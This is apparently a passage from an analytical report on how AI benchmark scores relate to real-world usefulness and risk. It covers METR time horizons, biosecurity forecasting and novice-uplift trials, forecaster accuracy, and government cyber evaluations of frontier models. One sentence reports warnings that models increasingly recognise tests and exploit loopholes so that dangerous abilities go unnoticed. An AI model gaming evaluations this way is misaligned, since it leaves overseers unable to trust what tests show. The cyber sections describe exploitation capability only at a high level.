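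Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they also had their own answers to the questions. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness failed in similar ways, so the model or harness probably doesn't explain the result. Anonymous peer review would remove the reviewers' bias, but because an agent can easily produce papers, a company could submit many and announce only the acceptances.

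### From 50% to 95% reliability

A model that completes half of its tasks may be of little use to someone who can't tell which half. On its older task set, METR measured a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These two points determine the slope of the logistic curve:

$$\beta=\frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)}\approx 0.585$$

The length of task that the model completes with probability p is then

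$$t_p=289\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}\ \text{minutes}$$

| Required success rate | Task length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 7 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 95% | 2 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 98% | 22 seconds | Extrapolation |

The extrapolated lengths depend heavily on which curve is fitted. METR has since found that other reasonable curves can double a recent model's 80% horizon. If the 80% horizon were 54 minutes and the 50% horizon stayed the same, the model would complete 20-minute tasks 90% of the time and 8-minute tasks 95% of the time. Faulty tasks also matter more at high success rates, because no model can reach 95% if correct work fails on more than 5% of the short tasks. The model's actual success rate on METR's shortest tasks, with the faulty ones removed, would be a better check than the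 formula.

The gap between the two measured horizons suggests that the model's failures depend heavily on the kind of task, not only on its length. If the model ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured 80% horizon is 27 minutes. A user who learns which kinds of task the model handles well can therefore delegate longer tasks than the table suggests.

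How much reliability a user needs depends on how easily they can check the result. Suppose a job takes H minutes by hand, and prompting the model and checking its work takes c minutes. If the user does the job by hand whenever the model fails, the model saves time on average when

$$pH>c$$

If a job takes a person an hour and checking an AI's attempt takes ten minutes, trying the AI first saves time on average when its success rate is above 17%. This holds only if the user catches every failure. If an undetected mistake could waste a week of work, a success rate of 80% may be far too low.

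### A correction from paired judgements

Anyone with paired judgements can convert a score into an estimate of deployed success. Let s be the share of work that passes the test, a the share of passing work that users accept, and b the share of failing work that they would accept anyway. The expected share of acceptable work is

$$D=sa+(1-s)b$$

For the SWE-bench patches, a is about 0.38. To estimate b, METR had maintainers look at failed patches for 27 bugs, and for only one bug had the tests rejected a valid patch, so b is about 0.04. An agent that scores 80% should then produce patches that maintainers accept about 31% of the time:

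$$0.8\times0.38+0.2\times0.04\approx0.31$$

An employer should compare this with the 68% for human patches, since no one in METR's review came close to 100%.

Both shares are uncertain. If the 265 decisions on passing patches were independent, the 95% interval for a would be 32% to 44%. The interval for b is almost zero to 19%. The low ends of both intervals give a deployed success rate of 26%, and the high ends give 39%. The true uncertainty is larger, because several patches addressed the same bug, four people made all the decisions, and METR did not choose the failed patches at random. OpenAI's finding that many SWE-bench tests reject correct solutions also suggests that b may be above 4%.

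The share of failing work that users would accept, b, matters most when scores are low. For an agent that scores 20%, the same interval for b gives a deployed success rate of 8% to 23%. Researchers who study a difficult benchmark should therefore spend much of their reviewing time on failures, which METR's maintainers rarely saw.

An employer can estimate a similar correction from her own work. If she takes 100 outputs that passed her tests and finds 38 acceptable, her 95% interval for a, the share of passing outputs that are acceptable, will run from about 28% to 48%. Although that interval is wide, her small sample may still be a better guide than METR's larger one, because her standards and tasks may be very different from those of open-source maintainers.

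### Why a correction expires

The correction assumes that *a* and *b* will stay the same, but METR's results already show that *a* varies between models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of bugs, 61 and 63. But based on the maintainers' decisions, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 8 minutes, partly because GPT-5 wrote worse code. Using the same correction for both would overestimate GPT-5 and underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

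The gap also varied between projects. The adjusted merge rate was 18 points below the benchmark score for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the difference between them may partly reflect how strict each reviewer was. Either way, the average would badly mislead an employer whose standards resemble the pytest reviewer's.

Developers can change how well a score predicts performance in use by aiming for a standard that the test doesn't measure. When OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, it told the model to follow the project's conventions and said the goal was "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says it based this instruction on one it uses in its own coding product. METR's agents wrote their patches before maintainers set the standard, so a correction based on those patches may well lower Astra's score too much.

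For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators. The center adjusted the judge until it accepted about the same share of work from four earlier systems as people did, but the adjustment no longer held when the center tried the judge on two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | About 3% |
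| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge can have let through at most 3% of the earlier systems' unacceptable work, but it must have let through at least 12% of GPT-5.5's. The Center explains that good judging requires opening files in professional software and inspecting them, which current AI does badly. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge that looked only at the picture would have rated the work highly.

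The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. An old correction can therefore still help in choosing between models even when it no longer helps in estimating how much of their work a client would accept. This also suggests caution about GDPval's automated grader. It agrees with human experts in 66% of comparisons, close to the 71% at which experts agree with each other, but high agreement on older models doesn't show that it will be accurate on newer ones.

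How quickly corrections become inaccurate depends partly on how AI improves. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI output on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks, collecting over 60,000 evaluations. They found that AI mostly improved continuously and across many tasks at once, with few abrupt jumps in narrow areas. If that holds, a correction for written work should lose accuracy gradually, and regular checks would catch the change.

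A company that already uses a model can check it on a sample of real requests, which reflects how often each task comes up. It should take a new sample whenever it changes the model, the harness or the kind of work. But real requests are also biased, because employees learn what the model does well and stop asking it for the rest. A high acceptance rate on their requests therefore doesn't mean that the model could take over the work they still do themselves.

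### Scores that are too low

Most of this evidence comes from studies whose designs are better suited to finding scores that are too high than scores that are too low. METR's maintainers reviewed 265 patches that had passed the tests and only 31 that had failed, so they had far fewer chances to find good patches that the tests had rejected.

Tests can also understate what a user would get because users write better instructions. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told the model to inspect its files as images before submitting them. The squares disappeared, and the share of comparisons GPT-5 won rose by five percentage points. An office worker who had seen the squares would probably have asked for the same check.

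A developer's willingness to ask for corrections also affects how well a score predicts performance in use. An agent that forgets the documentation fails METR's review, but a developer can point out the omission and get a corrected patch a few minutes later. METR suggests a study comparing how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch, which would account for both the benefit of a quick correction and the time taken by many rounds of them.

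## How forecasters and experts revised their views, and who was right

The record of how experts react to AI results is unusually good in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked experts in advance how particular results would change their estimates of a danger. One panel expected AI to pass a written test later than it did, and another expected more beginners to succeed in a laboratory with AI's help than actually did.

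### A virology test that AI passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The experts then gave new estimates for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% for the case in which AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

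Most of the experts expected this to happen after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio made the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 could already do it.

The two medians limit how likely such a result can have seemed. Suppose one expert held both estimates. If p is the probability that AI matches the virologists and r is the risk if it doesn't, then

$$0.3\%=1.5\%\times p+r(1-p)$$

Since r can't be negative, p is at most 20%. Learning that AI had matched the virologists should have raised this expert's estimate fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. That higher figure should already have allowed for the chance that the test was a poor guide. If the expert then lowered it, arguing that a test AI can pass so early must be easier than it looked, they would be counting the same doubt twice.

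The 1.5% may have been too high to begin with. The same experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That ability is much closer to causing an epidemic than a high test score is, so it is odd that they gave the score a slightly higher risk. They may have thought that a model with such a score would also help trained scientists. They lowered the 1.25% estimate to 0.4% for a scenario in which AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

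The institute's announcement doesn't report a second survey of these experts, so nobody can tell whether they would have kept to 1.5%. After publishing o3's result, the institute surveyed a different panel, and the median was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. This isn't a controlled comparison, because both the people and the questions had changed. But if most specialists had multiplied their estimates by five because of the result, the second median would probably have been higher.

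### Novices at a computer

A model's test score doesn't show what a beginner could do with it. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and gave them eight sets of computer-based tasks, the longest taking up to 13 hours. Participants had internet access in one condition, and in the other they also had several leading models, including o3.

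On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Across all the tasks, novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

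AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology design task. Novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. Everyone had received the scientific paper the task was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this meant novices didn't need AI to find the right information. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is less reliable than the others.

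The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. Novices were also poor judges of their own answers. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, and in a laboratory a wrong answer could ruin a week's work.

The improvement is too large to dismiss, but the design has weaknesses. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and they alternated between working with and without AI. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and some had tested language models before.

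### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial to test whether such help carries over to physical work. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The novices had eight weeks, the necessary materials and minimal instructions. The main outcome was the share who completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and using cells to produce a virus.

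*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the predictions of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
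| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The virologists were furthest off, mainly because they expected too much of novices without AI. The gain they expected from AI was close to the superforecasters' estimate. The differences between the groups are also uncertain, and none of the tests Parry and colleagues report for them is significant at the 5% level.

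The percentages correspond to five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the AI group runs from about 1% to 13%, which still excludes the median forecasts of 27% and 16%. The ratio of the two success rates is much less certain. The data are compatible with ratios from about 0.2 to 2.8, a range that includes the 2.25 implied by the full panel's medians. The trial therefore shows that forecasters expected far too many novices to succeed with AI, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that AI doubles a very low success rate.

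Requiring success on all three tasks magnifies forecasting errors. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, a forecast of 27% would mean a 65% chance of success on each one, and the result of 5.2% would mean 37%. A forecaster who overestimated the chance on each task by less than a factor of two would be too high by a factor of five overall. Real tasks aren't independent, since the same people tend to do well on all of them, but requiring all three successes still magnifies the error.

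The models in this trial date from about the same time as those Zhang and colleagues used, so newer technology can't explain why AI helped so much more with computer-based tasks. The more likely reason is that a novice in a laboratory has to keep cells alive and notice contamination, and may not know enough to describe the problem to the AI. The samples were small, so the difference could be due to chance, but a reader who had seen only the computer-based results would have expected a much larger benefit in the laboratory.

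### What the trial changed

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Keeping the estimate could be reasonable. The question included accidental laboratory leaks, and someone who thinks trained scientists cause most of the risk would learn little from a trial of novices. The trial also tested models that will be three years old by 2028.

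It is harder to tell whether the trial caused the reductions. If it did, the forecasters it surprised most should have been the most likely to lower their estimates. But 40% of the 15 forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately lowered theirs (six people), as did 40% of the other 50 (20 people). The accurate group's median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, a larger proportional drop than the whole panel's. Fifteen people are too few for a firm conclusion, and even they may have expected somewhat better results. But forecasters had also learned what the others predicted, and some may have moved their estimates towards the group's instead of responding to the trial.

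Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what a repeat of the trial with 2026 models would imply. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These forecasters would roughly double their estimate if the laboratory success rate rose fivefold, whereas the experts in the earlier survey would have multiplied theirs by five because of a written test. I would give more weight to these forecasters' figures, because success in the laboratory is closer to the danger than success on a written test.

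The trial had a much larger effect on predictions of later trials. The median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, after the same panel had expected 27% in 2025. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, but a trial's result can't be predicted that precisely. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, the result for a group of 77 would have a standard error of about three percentage points. Forecasters may also have overcorrected, since one trial of one generation of models is weak evidence about 2030.

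### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasters have underestimated benchmark progress for several years. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the knowledge test MMLU. Forecasters expected about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU by June 2022, but the best scores were about 50% and 67%.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

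| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results a probability two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But fast general progress would produce all four together, so they are much weaker evidence than that, perhaps not much stronger than one such result.

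Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had resolved. Both groups expected too much progress in green technology, but the superforecasters came closer. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, the experts expected $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters seem to predict less change than experts do, which helped them on hydrogen and in Active Site's trial but hurt them on AI benchmarks.

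Neither the individual forecasters in the tournament nor the median of their forecasts beat a rule that extended the current trend. This only partly supports the view that trends are a good guide, because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

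The apparent error of about five years is based on a section of only 15 problems, as a reader's comment under the institute's post points out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%. The experts' forecast of the published score was clearly too low, but the result is much weaker evidence of how far they had underestimated the models.

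Their forecasts of time horizons were low for a different reason. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. When the survey began, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

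Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in the rest of the year would mean one doubling every 216 days, slower than all three rates METR had published for the 50% horizon. The experts' longer forecast implied even slower growth. They gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Even if it did so on the first day of that year, each doubling would have taken about 560 days. The experts may be right that progress will slow, but nobody had yet seen it slow when they made their forecasts. METR may also be unable to tell with its current tasks, because Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was already at the limit of what they can measure reliably.

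### A small revision over nine months

The same survey repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panelists placed AI on a scale devised by forecaster Nate Silver. On this scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
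|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About three-quarters of the panelists stayed within one level of their first answer. Another 15% moved up by more than that, and 11% moved down by more than that. The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, mostly because superforecasters moved towards the experts.

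These changes are small, given that METR's longest 50% horizon grew from 3.6 hours to at least 16 over the same period. A panelist who had expected such growth would have had no reason to revise, but the experts' other forecasts suggest that most had not expected it. They may think that benchmark results are little help in predicting society in 2040, since adoption and regulation matter too, or they may be slow to change their minds. Either explanation would produce the same small revision, and the Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask panelists how much they trusted the benchmarks.

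Experts' views of long-term danger depend heavily on how fast they assume AI will improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. Nobody can score such forecasts soon, and accuracy on short-term questions doesn't tell us whose to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

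### Whether the errors run in opposite directions

The biology results suggest that forecasters underestimate AI on tests and overestimate it in real work. The experts who predicted that METR's developers would work much faster with AI fit this pattern, as do Daniel Kokotajlo's predictions from 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author helped write *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

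But these errors mostly come from different people answering different questions. A better test is whether the same people make opposite errors when forecasting benchmarks and real outcomes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* allows this test because 421 people forecast both for the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
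| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

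These forecasters did much better on benchmarks than the institute's panels. They were unusually interested in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, but that half was no more accurate than the rest. Their task was also easier than in the 2022 tournament because they forecast only one year ahead. They overestimated results on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later found faulty tests in it, which may explain part of the error.

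Respondents overestimated public concern more than threefold. The theory predicts an error in that direction, but the question measures what people worry about, not what AI achieves. They underestimated revenue by almost half. Some of that error came from the survey, which used an old figure for OpenAI and so gave starting revenue as $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

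Revenue and productivity can also diverge. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and people pay for tools they think are helping them. A forecaster could therefore underestimate AI sales and still overestimate how much the buyers gain.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of dangerous capability. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to judge anyone. The weapons question depended on OpenAI's rating, which OpenAI had first raised as a precaution, so the result does not establish Epoch AI's conclusion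 that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts create such weapons. A forecaster who expected no measurable help to novices would have scored worse on that question but better on Active Site's trial.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the speed in its *AI 2027* scenario. The group had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its market value reached $500 billion several months later than predicted. The group also found that AI was speeding up research less than predicted.

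So the scenario was too optimistic about a benchmark and slightly too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of the proposed pattern. Its error on research speed fits the pattern, but came mainly from its starting estimate. AI Futures Project explains that it published the scenario before METR's first developer trial appeared, and that it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a grader adds that the low grade reflects the correction to that estimate more than slow growth since then.

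The group graded its own predictions, and the 65% figure depends on choices it made in doing so. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and taking the median gives 84%. The group prefers 65% because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Progress on time horizons was slightly faster than in a typical run of the group's original model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 66% as fast as in its published graph, which contained an error. Readers saw the graph, so 66% is the fairer grade for the published forecast.

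Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Slow progress in 2025 was therefore evidence against that median, and the group moved its dates later that year, then earlier again in 2026.

The two trials that measured how much AI helps people both found less help than experts expected. But revenue grew faster than most forecasters thought it would, and people who followed AI closely were nearly right about several benchmarks. These records don't support a general rule that errors on benchmarks and on real outcomes go in opposite directions. A forecaster who wants to correct for past errors should correct separately for scores, revenue and productivity, and should check who made those errors.

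### Disputes about the questions

A forecaster's record also depends on how the question was worded and how the answers were reported. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The institute then reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

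*A major flaw*, a forum post from November 2025, objects that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert's expected vote share is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%, more than twice the probability they give to rapid progress. The institute accepted the criticism, and by early December it had changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

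The post also argues that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected less had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower progress too, that other questions allow for a wider range of outcomes, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. This defends the question as a way to rank scenarios, but presenting a demanding scenario as slow may still have led people to expect more, and the author acknowledged that framing matters.

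*A major flaw* gives another example that bears on the biology forecasts. In 2023 the institute asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as one chance in some number and saw examples of rare events. *A major flaw* treats this as a problem of measuring very small probabilities, separate from the wording of the scenarios. That distinction is fair, but the outbreak risks of 0.3% and 0.2% are small probabilities too. The direction in which each person revised is therefore more trustworthy than either median, provided both surveys used the same answer format.

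Summaries can also mislead. In February 2026 the institute's blog described superforecasters as the "most bullish" group about AI's ability to forecast, because they expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on a test called ForecastBench by 2028 (their median date), while experts expected 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the blog left out an explanation in the full report, which was that many respondents thought the test favoured AI because it uses a human score from 2024, includes many questions about weather and financial data, and gives AI systems repeated attempts. An early date could therefore reflect distrust of the test. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in this conclusion, but the quoted explanations support it.

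Whether an event counts can even depend on how the question is worded. In the panel's May and June survey, experts gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count because the models were already public.

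### Generalising from what an AI gets right

Many of these forecasts required people to infer how an AI would do on one task from its success on another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people make such inferences, across 79 tasks from two standard collections of test questions. A program could learn to predict people's guesses, but the models' successes often didn't follow the same patterns. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

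Dreyfuss and Raux, in *Human Learning about AI*, studied one likely cause. People judge a task's difficulty by how hard it would be for a person, so they treat an AI's success on a hard task, or its failure on an easy one, as strong evidence about everything else it can do. This is reasonable when judging a person, because someone who can solve difficult equations can nearly always add, but it works badly for AI, which can fail at the easy task and still do well overall. In a field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot, people lost more trust after a useless answer that looked unlike a human mistake than after an equally useless one that a person might have given.

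This habit could explain why forecasters expected so much from Active Site's trial. A person who matches leading virologists on a troubleshooting test has almost certainly grown cells and could probably teach a beginner to do it, but an AI can match them without having done any lab work. The trial's forecasters took part in neither experiment, so this is a guess. Researchers could test it by asking a new panel to forecast novices' success after telling only half the panel the AI's test score.

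## How governments act on evaluation results

An official who reads that an AI model has passed a test must make the same kind of inference as these forecasters, and then decide whether to act. Officials learn of results from laboratories' reports, government bodies that get early access to models, and the press. In response, they may revise a public estimate, place a model in a legal category, restrict who may use it, or ask for more tests.

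Bengio and colleagues call the main obstacle an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in the real world. They think benchmarks often overstate usefulness, but also warn that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Officials therefore can't correct for the gap by discounting every score. Doing so might improve a minister's estimate of how much time AI would save the civil service, but it could badly mislead a minister assessing whether AI can help someone attack a hospital's computers.

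### The UK's estimates of cyber progress

The UK's AI Security Institute gives models hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, and calculates an 80% time horizon from the results. In December 2025 the UK's science department, DSIT, announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 the institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. A one-hour horizon would grow to 8 hours in two years at the old rate and to about 34 hours at the new one.

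Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either rate implied. The AI Security Institute wrote in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it could not yet tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks were too easy to settle this. Only six take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the results don't show at what length its success rate would fall to 80%.

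The institute had made the tasks harder by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, models succeeded too often for the institute to calculate horizons. The limit keeps new results comparable with old ones, but it also means the results understate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

The earlier revision had firmer support. The 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. The institute also found a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, in METR's results on software tasks. That agreement doesn't rule out a shared flaw, since both organisations use self-contained tasks and have timed few people on the longest ones.

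Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said the institute's tests showed cyber capabilities advancing much faster than expected. This is an unusually clear case of an official crediting an evaluation with changing expectations. The institute then told organisations to invest in basic security, which is worthwhile whether the doubling time is eight months or four. The doubling time matters more to a government deciding how soon it must replace old computer systems.

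### Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The paper also reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for a working attack in the evening and had one by morning.

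Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic could not safely describe them. Carlini and colleagues published digital fingerprints of some of their findings, which will let readers confirm later that Anthropic had those findings in April. They also hired security professionals, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. This is good evidence that many of the flaws were real and serious. But Anthropic had sent the reviewers the flaws it considered most severe, so the rate of agreement may not hold for the thousands of other flaws.

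The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provided an independent check. The institute built a simulated company network and estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to take it over. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, though it got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers, not on the equipment itself.

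The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. This finding is much narrower than Anthropic's claim about every major operating system and browser, and neither confirms nor contradicts it.

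A newer version of the model later took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the industrial attack in 3 of 10. The older version had taken over the company network in 3 attempts, but with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the success rate is 7% to 65% for the older version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the newer version as the one that Glasswing's members received on 7 April. If so, an official who relied on the institute's first results was reading about a weaker model than the one already in use.

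### Why 72% became 4.4%

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and they could point to its test on the Firefox browser as support. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 categories of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 181 of 250 trials (72.4%) and gained partial control in another 29. Opus 4.6 had fully succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

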